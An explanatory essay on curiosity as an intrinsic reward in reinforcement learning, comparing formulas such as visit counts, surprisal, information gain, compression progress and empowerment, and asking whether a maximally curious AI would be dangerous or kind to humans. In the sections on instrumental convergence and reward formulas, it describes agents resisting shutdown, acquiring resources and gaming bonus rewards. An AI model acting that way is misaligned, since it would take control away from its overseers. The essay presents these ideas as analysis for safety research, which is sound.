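# Does maximising curiosity make AI agents dangerous, and would an AI curious about humans be kind to them?

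## Curiosity in machines and the two questions it raises

In artificial intelligence research, curiosity usually means a reward that a learning program gets for finding something out, whether or not the discovery helps with any task. Researchers have worked on such programs since the early 1990s. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) counts a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber among the origins of the field, and describes a curious agent as one that has no task to solve yet and is "learning for the sake of learning". Researchers have since used the idea to build robots that choose their own exercises and programs that play difficult video games. Curiosity entered the debate about AI safety in 2023, when Elon Musk proposed it as a way to make very capable AI safe for people.

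That proposal raises the questions of whether a drive to learn makes an AI system more dangerous and whether curiosity about humans would lead it to treat them well. Both answers depend on the kind of drive, and most of the terms for describing such drives come from reinforcement learning.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, describes their interaction as a loop. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation (such as a camera image or the next screen of a game), and the agent updates its internal record of the situation and acts again. The policy is the rule that picks each action. A reward is a number that scores each step, and training adjusts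 the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards.

Later rewards usually count for less. Engineers choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and have the agent maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the present step. In Murphy's example, a corridor has five cells, and the only reward is 1 for entering the cell at one end. With γ at 0.9, the step into that cell is worth 1, the step before it 0.9, and the step before that 0.81. An agent that has these values takes the step with the highest value. With γ at 0, only the last step has any value, so everywhere else the agent has no reason to prefer one direction to the other.

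The agent doesn't start out knowing these values, and it has to reach the reward by chance at least once before it can learn them.

### Why engineers add a reward for learning

The reward in the corridor is extrinsic, meaning that it comes from success at a task that someone else set for the agent. Points in a game and a score for delivering a parcel are also extrinsic rewards. In many tasks this reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero at almost every step, and then the ordinary ways of trying things out stop working. The simplest of them takes the best action known so far most of the time and a random one occasionally. That is enough in a corridor of five cells. But if reaching the reward takes one particular sequence of twenty moves, with four options at each, an agent that moves at random has about one chance in a trillion of finding it.

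The standard example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game in which the player searches an underground temple for keys and treasure. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) uses it as the typical case of sparse reward, because points arrive only after a long run of specific actions. The survey judges such environments almost impossible to solve with ordinary exploration. Rewards can also be deceptive. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent guided only by extrinsic reward may settle for a mediocre policy because the first rewards it found led it there.

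Engineers therefore use intrinsic reward, which the training software computes from the agent's own learning or state of knowledge, whatever the task. Murphy describes a simple kind, a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent has tried an action in a given situation. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, such a bonus rewards the agent for reaching an unfamiliar room long before it scores a point, so it can start learning earlier. An agent that keeps reaching new rooms is also much more likely to find a key. Engineers commonly multiply the bonus by a constant that sets its weight and add it to the extrinsic reward, as in *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), but they can also drop the extrinsic reward altogether.

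An agent's exploration can be directed without an intrinsic reward for learning. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) mentions "optimism in face of uncertainty", a principle under which the agent treats untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. So an engineer who came to think curiosity was risky would not have to go back to random moves.

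Engineers add a bonus reward to help an agent learn its task, but training maximises the total reward, whether or not the task gets done. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a little extra reward for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again instead of playing the match. One form of bonus avoids this problem. Each situation gets a fixed score, and the agent earns the (discounted) difference between the score of the situation it reaches and the score of the one it left, so it gains nothing by going back and forth. A bonus of this form doesn't change which policy is best. A curiosity reward need not have this form, so an agent with such a reward may end up doing something other than its task.

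### Terminal and instrumental curiosity

Agents can seek knowledge without any intrinsic reward for it, only because it helps them reach some other goal. This is called instrumental curiosity. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the usual measure of what information is worth to such an agent, which is the expected result of its best decision with the information minus the expected result of its best decision without it. In the standard idealised model, this value is never negative, and it is zero for information that will never change the agent's decisions. For example, a delivery robot gains from learning which lift is out of order, but not from learning who designed the lift.

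An agent with terminal curiosity would still place some value on knowing the designer's name, because it values knowledge as an end. "Valuing" an outcome here means only that the agent's choices favour it, even if that means giving up some of something else, and implies no feelings. People seem to have both kinds of curiosity. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) treat a person's causal model of the world as useful only to the extent that it leads to useful action, but they list an "intrinsic value of understanding" separately among human goals.

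Human curiosity about a particular question also ends once the question is answered. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone reading a novel who comes across a dark stain on the wall of a tidy room. The reader wants to know how it got there, and stops wondering once the book explains it. The reader may well go back to the bookshop the next day, but for a different book. The paper lists this stopping as one of five properties of human curiosity that most curious machines lack.

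Much of the theory and most of the worry concern a more extreme, idealised agent, the curiosity maximiser, whose only goal is to get as much intrinsic reward for learning as it can. When it has nothing more to learn about one subject, it moves on to the next, and it never stops. Nobody has built a strict curiosity maximiser, and how closely real systems resemble one is an empirical question.

Rewarding an agent for learning during training is different from producing an agent that values learning afterwards. The reward shapes the policy only during training, after which engineers can switch off the reward and keep the policy. That policy may contain a few habits that were once rewarded, such as trying every door. It may contain instrumental curiosity, because exploring helped with the task. Or it may contain a curiosity drive, a lasting tendency to seek new knowledge for its own sake. All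 three produce similar behaviour in training, where exploring increases reward in any case, and the behaviour differs only when exploring stops being useful.

A company may also want its system to be curious and fail to make it so. Musk conceded this in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "I'm not saying the AI will necessarily adhere to its mission".

### Two ideas about goals

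We can infer little about an agent's goals from how capable it is. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. One of his examples is a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi. He argues that a very intelligent agent might not discover moral truths and act on them, because it could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty grasps such truths. The thesis is about which agents could exist, and he adds that giving an agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity and benevolent concern for others as separate items among the values a superintelligence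 need not share with us.

Agents with very different final goals can have reason to take many of the same steps. An agent can't pursue its goal once it stops running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Energy, matter and computing power help with most projects, so it also has a reason to acquire them. Bostrom, building on work by Stephen Omohundro, calls this instrumental convergence, and he includes better technology and many kinds of information among the things most agents would have reason to seek. Giving an agent a modest goal doesn't necessarily prevent this. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep checking that there really were 32, and keep gathering resources for further checks, as long as it had nothing better to do. Its instrumental curiosity would have no limit, even though it had no terminal curiosity. Agents have less reason to acquire resources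 when doing so uses up more than it gains, or when rivals already hold them.

### The two questions

The first question is whether maximising curiosity makes an agent more dangerous than the same agent without it. Here "more dangerous" means more likely to harm people or escape their control. If instrumental convergence is right, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any open-ended goal is dangerous to some degree, so showing that a curiosity maximiser would gather resources and resist shutdown doesn't yet show that curiosity made it more dangerous. That requires comparing it with an agent that has the same abilities and task but no reward for learning. A pure curiosity maximiser would have no goal left without curiosity, so the fair comparison is with an equally capable agent that has some other goal.

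Intrinsic reward could make an agent dangerous in two ways. It might give the agent a worse goal, or it might leave the goal unchanged and make the agent better at reaching it, which is why engineers use it. An agent that explores well finds more ways to do its job, but also more ways to do things nobody wanted. Anything that makes AI more capable carries this second danger.

The second question is whether curiosity about humans implies benevolence, meaning care for others' welfare for their sake. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports that Musk presented his new company xAI in July 2023 with the words "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He believes an AI of this kind is the safest to build. Schmidhuber, who has been designing curious agents for more than three decades, also expects curiosity to protect humans, but for different reasons. Most people who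 doubt that it would start from Bostrom's two theses.

People who discuss this question often slide between three claims, and they are far from equally strong:

1. Existence: the AI keeps humans in existence.
2. Freedom: the AI also leaves them free to run their own lives.
3. Welfare: the AI cares how their lives go, for their sake.

The existence claim is weaker than it sounds because it is about humanity, so it would hold even if only a few people survived. It holds in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which Shin brings up. In the story, a supercomputer has wiped out all but five people and keeps them alive to torture them.

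Musk himself has used a gentler comparison. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of an interview from October of that year, reports him likening humans under superintelligence to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which people watch from a distance and do not try to rule. On this comparison, humans would survive and have some freedom, but only within limits that others set and can change. Their welfare would not be assured, because a visitor may watch a sick chimpanzee with great interest and do nothing to help it.

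Nor would a curious AI necessarily protect human freedom. In a December interview, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) again presents in edited translation, Musk suggests that an AI's objective could be to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. Whether or not that is a good objective, it is different from curiosity. An AI that had it would protect human freedom because its designers had made freedom a goal, so its behaviour would not show whether curiosity alone would have led it to do the same.

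The claims are ordered by ambition, and the order isn't strictly logical. A being that cared a great deal about human welfare might restrict human freedom for that reason, as parents do with small children. More importantly, evidence for one claim doesn't carry over to the next. A good argument that a curious AI would prefer to have humans around supports the first claim, but anyone who wants to establish the third needs further argument.

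## How curiosity is written as a reward

The weighted sum of the two kinds of reward has a simple formula:

r = r_ext + β·r_int

Here r is the agent's total reward for one step, r_ext is the extrinsic part and r_int is the intrinsic part. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes β as a weight that balances the two. Suppose a delivery robot can earn 10 points of extrinsic reward by delivering a parcel, or 20 points of intrinsic reward by spending the same time in an unmapped corridor. With β at 0.1, the corridor is worth only 2 points, so the robot does better to deliver the parcel. With β at 1, the corridor is worth 20 points, so it does better to explore.

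A value of β that works in one game may be useless in another, because the size of the intrinsic reward differs between environments and changes during training. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, address this by dividing the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much its totals vary. Engineers can also reduce β during training, an option that *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes in its formula. If β reaches zero, the agent trains only on its original task from then on.

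If engineers set r_ext to zero, the value of β no longer affects which policy is best, because it multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The agent then has no task and no penalties. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) gives bumping into a wall as an example of negative extrinsic reward. Without r_ext, a collision doesn't reduce the agent's reward unless it interferes with learning.

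Even the signal that a game has ended can reveal information about the task, because an agent that only tries to stay alive scores well in some games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) therefore removed that signal along with the score. They write that for the resulting agent, death is "to be avoided only if it is boring".

What such an agent does depends on the formula for r_int. To compare the main formulas, suppose an agent can watch any of three screens, each of which shows one plain image per second, either black or white:

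- The coin: each image is black or white at random, like the flip of a fair coin, and the agent knows the odds.
- The pattern: the same ten images repeat for ever, five black and five white. The agent knows that they repeat every ten images, but it starts out treating all 1,024 possible sequences of ten as equally likely.
- The wall: every image is white, and the agent knows this.

### Counting visits

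A common formula for the bonus that shrinks with repeated visits is

r_int = 1/√N(s)

A curiosity bonus can be written as 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. In worlds small enough for the agent to keep a table of every situation, this bonus balances exploring and collecting known rewards almost optimally, even when much of what happens is random, according to *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

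The table is useless in large worlds because a robot's camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) gets around this with pseudo-counts. A program estimates how common an image is, then sees it again and revises the estimate. If the estimate rises sharply, the image was unfamiliar. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the formula for the pseudo-count, which is roughly 1/(ratio − 1), where the ratio is the new estimate divided by the old one. If the estimate doubles, the pseudo-count is 1. If it rises by one per cent, the pseudo-count is 100, and so the bonus is 0.1.

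However, rare things need not teach the agent anything. The wall keeps earning a little reward forever, although the agent already knows it completely. The coin earns more than the wall because it shows two images, and the count for each grows more slowly. The reward also depends on what the engineers count. If they count single images, the coin and the pattern earn about the same. If they count runs of ten images, the pattern soon repeats a single run, while the coin has 1,024 possible runs and keeps producing new ones. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) make the general point in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that when there are more possible objects than an agent can ever meet, novelty depends entirely on how a model groups them.

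### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, used a different reward. A neural network predicted what the agent would sense next from everything it had sensed and done so far, and the agent earned reward in proportion to the network's errors. One common version of this reward is called surprisal:

r_int = −log₂ p(o)

Here o is what the agent observes and p(o) is the probability its forecast gave that observation. An observation with a forecast probability of 1/2 gives a reward of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 gives 3 bits, and one with probability 1 gives none. Many programs forecast an image instead of a probability, and their reward is the squared distance between the forecast and the real image.

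An agent watching the coin earns 1 bit per flip for ever, because watching never makes the next flip easier to predict. Watching the pattern earns it 1 bit for each of the first ten images, after which it knows the sequence and the reward stops. Watching the wall earns it nothing. So an agent that maximises surprise over a long enough time never stops watching the coin.

This is the noisy-TV problem, named after a television that shows only static. The agent gets stuck watching it because each new frame is a surprise. Schmidhuber admits that the 1990 design rested on the optimistic assumption that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high.

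Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, show exactly where the fault lies. For an ideal predictor, they prove that

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible noise

Information gain is what the agent learns from the observation about how the world works. Irreducible noise is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew all of this. Each coin flip has a surprisal of 1, with 0 from information gain and 1 from noise. Each of the pattern's first ten images also has a surprisal of 1, but all of it is information gain. An agent rewarded for surprisal therefore gets the same reward for both. In a world without randomness, the noise is always zero, so surprisal is a good measure of learning.

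A noisy TV doesn't have to be a television. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can forecast where each leaf will be, so an agent that predicts every pixel would stay curious about the leaves for ever, although they make no difference to it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module tries to leave such things out of the prediction. It works in three steps:

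1. One network looks at two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do this it learns a short numerical summary of each image, φ, which needs to contain only what helps with the guess.
2. A second network takes the current summary and the chosen action, and forecasts the next summary.
3. The agent's reward is the error of that forecast.

The formula is

r_int = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

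where φ(s′) is the summary of the next image, φ̂(s′) is the forecast of it, and η is a constant that sets the scale. The leaves say nothing about the agent's last action, so the summary has no reason to include them and they should earn no reward.

This works less well when the agent causes some of the noise. If it holds the remote control of a noisy TV, it can reward itself by changing channels without learning anything, as Burda and colleagues showed in their large-scale study. The summary may also leave out too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted it to include things that affect the agent but that the agent can't control, such as a car driven by someone else. But the first network is trained only to guess the agent's own actions, and information about the car may not help with that, so the agent could be curious about very little beyond its own effects on the world.

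### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, keeps prediction error as the reward but gives the agent something else to predict. The engineers create a neural network f with random settings and never change it. It turns any image x into a list of numbers, which mean nothing in particular. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers for the images that the agent has seen, and the agent earns the remaining error:

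r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error tends to be high for unfamiliar images and low for familiar ones, so the method in effect measures novelty. The same image always produces the same numbers, so there is no randomness in what the second network has to predict. Once it has learned the black image and the white one, the agent stops earning reward from the coin.

In principle, the second network could become a perfect copy of the first. It would then make no errors on new images either, and the reward would vanish everywhere. To test whether this happens, Burda and colleagues trained the second network on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit, then measured its error on new examples of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, as a measure of novelty should, and ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy. But *Self-supervised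 network distillation* reports that the reward fades over a long training run as the second network adapts, and that the method works only if the first network starts with suitable settings. A given amount of this reward is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows in advance how quickly the error will fall with repeated visits.

Real static causes more trouble than two plain images do, because each frame is new. Hou and colleagues list random network distillation among the methods that need huge amounts of data to filter out noise reliably. Because the method scores images one at a time, it can't distinguish two images shown in a pattern from the same two shown in a random order set by a coin.

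### Information gain

A more direct approach is to reward only the first term in the equation of Elmoznino and colleagues. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works, with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities after every observation. Its reward is the size of the change:

r_int = Σ p′(θ)·log₂[p′(θ)/p(θ)]

The sum is over all hypotheses θ, where p(θ) is the probability of θ before the observation and p′(θ) is its probability afterward. Statisticians call this sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Schmidhuber and colleagues used it as a curiosity reward in 1995.

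The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the pattern. Each of the first ten images rules out half of the remaining hypotheses and doubles the probability of the rest, so the agent gains log₂ 2, or 1 bit, per image. After ten images, the agent has gained 10 bits and has only one hypothesis left, so it gets no more reward from the pattern. It never gets any reward from the coin, because it starts with only one hypothesis about the coin and no flip can change that.

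If the agent did have doubts about the coin, it would have something to learn. Suppose it thought there was an even chance that the coin was a trick one that always came up black. The first flip would then earn about 0.31 bits on average, and the average total over all flips could never exceed 1 bit. So an information-gain agent might look at a noisy TV for a while, but its reward for watching would dwindle, which would give it a reason to leave.

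The formula rewards changes in the agent's beliefs, whether or not they bring it closer to the truth. An agent certain that the pattern was just another coin would earn no reward for watching it, however often the same ten images repeated, because it would have no other hypothesis to shift its belief towards. An agent can also earn reward when an unlucky run of evidence leads it towards a false belief. It can therefore have a lot of one quality in Musk's phrase "maximally curious and truth-seeking" without much of the other.

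Information gain is hard to compute in practice because a game or a street allows far too many hypotheses to list, let alone update after every step. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether they could compute the reward using only the predictions of a large sequence model, the kind of network behind language models. They proved that no reward built from finitely many such predictions matches information gain in every environment of a broad class. In simpler settings, where the result of an action doesn't depend on the current situation, they found a reward that approaches information gain over long runs.

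### Learning progress and compression progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 answer to the noisy TV was to reward improvements in prediction instead of errors. In modern notation the reward for learning progress is

r_int = log₂ p_new(o) − log₂ p_old(o)

where p_old(o) is the probability the predictor gave to an observation before learning from it, and p_new(o) is the probability it gives to the same observation afterwards. For each of the pattern's first ten images the probability rises from one half to one, which earns 1 bit. For the coin it stays at one half and earns nothing. In this example learning progress comes to exactly the same as information gain, but the agent needs only a predictor and no list of hypotheses.

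The 1991 program had a second network that learned to forecast how much the predictor would change. Noise gave the predictor wildly varying targets, but these hardly changed it in the long run, and the second network could learn that.

Repeatedly comparing the old predictor with the new one takes a lot of computing. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a feasible way to measure learning progress, and they gave this as one reason to reward prediction errors instead, while filtering out what the agent could not affect. Hou and colleagues propose a method that needs less computing. One network predicts the next observation, and another estimates how wrong the previous version of the first network would have been. The reward is the logarithm of that estimated old error minus the logarithm of the actual new error. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that this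 reward is zero exactly when the predictor has learned nothing.

Schmidhuber generalised the idea in what is now the best-known formal theory of machine curiosity. The theory gives the designer four instructions. The agent should store everything it has sensed and done. It should keep trying to compress that record, which means finding a shorter description from which it could rebuild the whole. It should receive a reward for every bit it saves. And it should choose its actions to get as much of this reward as possible. The reward, compression progress, is

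r_int = L_old(h) − L_new(h)

where h is the agent's history so far, and L_old and L_new are the numbers of bits that the old and new compressors need to store it. Both compressors have to work on the same history, or the agent would lose reward simply by collecting more data.

Schmidhuber's example of a large saving in bits is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that lets one describe the paths of countless falling objects far more briefly than a list of their positions would. He uses the same idea to explain art, music and jokes. He considers a thing beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter. An agent gets bored in a dark room because it has nothing left to compress, and in front of white noise because it can't compress any of the data.

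Compression progress can differ greatly from information gain, even for the same discovery. Suppose the agent didn't know that the pattern repeated and stored 1,000 images at one bit each. Once it notices the repetition, it needs only 10 bits for the sequence and, say, another 20 for the instruction to repeat it a hundred times, which saves 970 bits. The information gain is only about 30 bits, because it measures the change in the agent's beliefs and doesn't count how many old images the new idea explains. If the agent had noticed the repetition after 100 images, it would have saved only 70 bits. Rewarding compression progress therefore gives the agent more for the same discovery when it comes later, and an agent might even gain reward from puzzles it made itself.

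What counts as noise also depends on the observer. The digits of pi look random to any program that only gathers statistics, but a short program can compute them. An agent with a weak compressor would find nothing to learn in the digits, while an agent with a stronger one could compress them greatly.

Schmidhuber's theory does not address whether curiosity is safe. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent with its future tasks, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat", that is, harm the curious agent itself. His reward has no term for harm to the agent or to anyone else.

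### Interestingness as a forecast

When an agent is rewarded for progress, it learns what an activity was worth only after it has made the effort. This matters little when looking takes little effort. But a system that chooses its own experiments or training data has to decide how to use its computing time before it knows the result. Schmidhuber and Vincent Herrmann took up this problem in *Position*, a position paper for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. In their conference slides, they define interestingness as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement". On this definition, a thing is interesting because the agent expects to learn more from it.

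Herrmann and Schmidhuber formalise this idea by treating the agent's compressed experience as a string of bits and adding the new object to the end. They then consider the length of the shortest program that can produce the combined string within a given number of steps. Allowing more steps sometimes reduces this length, and each reduction counts as a discovery. They join the object to the agent's experience because an object that looks random by itself may still help explain older data. For example, a cipher key may look random but explain coded messages the agent has already stored.

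The paper's main result is a way to forecast the next drop. The forecast depends mostly on the stagnation length, which is the distance, in bits of complexity, between the last drop and the point the search has reached. Under two of the paper's three general assumptions about what kinds of data the world contains, the chance of any further drop is roughly 2 to the power of minus the stagnation length. That would be about one in a thousand at a length of 10 and about one in a million at 20, although the formula allows for a correction that depends on the size of the data. Under the third assumption, which makes data that take a long time to compute very improbable, the chance is close to zero as soon as progress stops.

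These theorems involve running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran experiments on three very simple computing systems. They ran every program up to a certain length for up to 100,000 steps each. This came to about 120 million programs in one system, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third. The longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained on average, as the theory predicts.

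The new definition makes interest a forecast, which can be wrong. An agent with no prior information about the three screens could not at first tell the coin from the pattern. After a few hundred images with no progress on the coin, it would have good reason to stop watching. But the same rule would make it give up on a subject that required a long period without progress before the next discovery. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that such subjects exist. They suspect that weather and living things offer new regularities at level after level, and that an agent studying them should consider the whole record of past progress, not just how recent the last step was. They have not worked out a theory for that case.

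### Empowerment

Empowerment often appears on lists of intrinsic rewards beside the curiosity formulas, but it pays for influence and not for knowledge. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it as

E = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action and S′ is what its sensors read afterwards. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the number of bits that the reading reveals about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose between its actions.

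When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. An agent in front of four doors to four different rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. If all the doors are locked, it is zero. An agent that observes pure noise also has zero empowerment, because its actions don't affect what it observes.

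An agent that can only watch the coin, the pattern and the wall therefore has no empowerment at any of them. If it gets a switch that turns the wall black or white, it has 1 bit of empowerment there for as long as the switch works. This is true even if the agent already knows everything about the switch and never uses it. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it does.

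Empowerment was developed to capture what several human drives have in common, such as the drives to accumulate money, stay healthy and become the leader of a gang. Most of Bostrom's agents would seek resources only as a means to other goals, but an agent that maximises empowerment would value control for its own sake. However, the measure covers only control over the agent's own future sensor readings, which may amount to no more than being able to switch a light on and off.

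Researchers sometimes combine the two kinds of drive. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) tests agents whose reward is the sum or the product of information gain and empowerment, on the grounds that an agent needs a good model of its world before it can work out how much influence it has. A system described as curious may therefore also be rewarded for control, and the only way to tell is to check its reward formula.

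### Why "maximally curious" has no single meaning

The table shows the reward each formula would give for 1,000 images on each screen. The values assume a perfect learner and separate counts for each screen. The row for compression progress also assumes that the agent stores all the images before it notices that they repeat.

| Intrinsic reward | Coin | Pattern | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts, per image | about 87 | about 87 | about 62 |
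| Surprise | about 1,000 bits | 10 bits | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 10 bits | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 10 bits | 0 |
| Compression progress | 0 | about 970 bits | 0 |
| Empowerment, without a switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximised curiosity would behave differently depending on how curiosity was defined. If it maximised surprise, it would watch the coin for ever. If its reward were based on visit counts, it would divide its time between all three screens. If it maximised information gain, it would watch the pattern for ten seconds and then have no reason to prefer any screen.

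Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, found a similar split in a slightly richer setting. They imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes an irreversible choice between inspecting the machine and keeping its colourful display. Inspecting the machine tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off the display. The display responds to button presses and also produces random colours by a rule the agent already knows. If the alarm rings, the agent will hear it whichever option it chose.

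An agent can find out whether the alarm will ever ring only by inspecting the machine, because without an inspection it can never be sure that a long silence will last. Agents that maximise surprise or empowerment skip the inspection and keep the display. An agent with a count-based reward does the same if the engineers add up its reward over 64 steps or more. An agent that maximises information gain inspects the machine if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

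If later rewards count in full and the agent has unlimited time, even information gain no longer favours inspection. Every policy then earns 2 bits on average, because an agent that keeps the display also grows more confident as the silence continues. The discount factor can therefore determine whether a curious agent inspects or waits. Viteri and colleagues designed the alarm to separate the formulas, and their proofs are about perfect maximisers, so the example doesn't show how often trained agents face such a choice.

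Whether a curious agent is dangerous depends more on which of these rewards it maximises than on the fact that all of them are called "curiosity". An agent rewarded for surprise has little reason to leave a noisy TV, although it might have a reason to stop people from unplugging the TV. An agent rewarded for information or compression has to keep finding new things to study. An agent rewarded for empowerment has a reason to keep its options open even when nothing is left to learn.

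### Curiosity that an answer can satisfy

Some researchers doubt that any of these formulas describes what people normally mean by curiosity. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, object that a reward for being in a situation teaches the agent to return to that situation or similar ones. Their example is a mug with writing that runs out of sight around the side. Someone who wants to know what it says turns the mug instead of continuing to stare at the visible half.

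Psychologists call this specific curiosity, the desire for one particular piece of information. In their longer paper on its five properties, Ady and colleagues list four besides stopping when satisfied:

- Directedness: the learner heads for the place where it expects to find the answer.
- Voluntary exposure: it seeks out situations that will make it curious, like the reader who goes back to the bookshop.
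- Transience: the curiosity is temporary.
- Coherent long-term learning: the separate questions add up to connected knowledge.

The idea of a known unknown underlies all of these. A curious person has a rough concept of the missing fact before finding it and can use that concept to plan the search.

To show that a machine could have some of these properties, Ady and colleagues built a small agent that moves around a grid of 11 by 11 squares. The central square makes the agent curious, and the program then picks a target square near the top where the agent will find its answer. A temporary set of values leads the agent straight to the target and disappears once it arrives, while a permanent set records its long-term preferences. After 5,000 steps, averaged over 30 trials, the central square had the highest permanent value and the target squares had very little. The agent had learned to return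 to the square where it became curious rather than to the squares where it found answers.

The researchers programmed which square would make the agent curious and where each answer would be, so the experiment doesn't show that a machine can notice gaps in its own knowledge. They present it as a proof of concept.

Their objection is also a serious problem for surprisal, which keeps rewarding the agent for watching the coin. It is less serious for information gain and learning progress, which already stop rewarding the agent once it has its answer, as they do after ten images of the pattern. But neither formula specifies a question for the agent to answer. The agent goes wherever it expects to gain the most bits, and it values two missing facts equally if they would change its beliefs by the same amount.

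Being satisfied by answers would not limit an agent's overall curiosity, since the agent in the grid kept returning to the central square for another question.

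## What theorems say about ideal curious agents

Theorists can prove general results about curious agents if they ignore the limits of real computers. They usually start from AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter set out in a 2005 book. Aslanides's online guide *AIXIjs* describes AIXI and its variants as attempts to work out what rational behaviour would be if computation weren't an issue.

AIXI chooses each action in three steps:

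1. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each environment ν gets a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A world that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one in a million.
2. After every observation, it raises the weight of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the weight of the others.
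3. It works out how much reward each possible plan would earn on average across all the weighted environments, and takes the first action of the best plan.

No computer could carry out this calculation. A theorem about AIXI can show what an agent would do if it pursued a goal perfectly, but not how closely a real agent would match that behaviour.

AIXI's curiosity is purely instrumental. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, it explores only when it expects the result to be useful, and it stops once it is certain enough about its environment. An agent with a bonus for novelty has a reason to keep exploring. AIXI is therefore a natural comparison for an equally capable agent that wants knowledge for its own sake.

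### Replacing reward with knowledge

Laurent Orseau designed such an agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). It reasons and plans much as AIXI does, but it has no reward from outside and needs no teacher. Its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. In a paper from the same year, Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write its utility as

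u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is the agent's history of actions and observations, and ρ(h) is the total starting weight of all the environments that are consistent with that history. Each environment that the agent rules out makes ρ(h) smaller, so the utility rises towards zero. The agent looks ahead to a fixed point in the future and chooses the actions that should leave as little weight as possible by then. A close relative of this agent maximises −log₂ ρ(h) instead, which is the surprisal from the previous section added up over the whole history.

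The 2011 agent assumes its world is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always produce the same observations, and in such a world surprise is a good measure of learning. But suppose the agent can watch either the random coin or the repeating pattern. It has no concept of a fair coin, so it treats the flips as the output of some long program it hasn't identified yet. After 20 images of the pattern, ρ(h) is 1/1,024, because the agent learned only from the first ten. After 20 flips of the coin, it is about one in a million, and it halves with every further flip. The agent therefore prefers the coin and would count every flip as a discovery, which is the noisy TV problem.

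Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter removed this fault in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). Their agent also considers environments with randomness, and its utility is the information it gains about which environment it is in. One possible environment is a fair coin. Once that environment has nearly all the weight, further flips hardly change any weights, so the agent gains almost no utility by watching.

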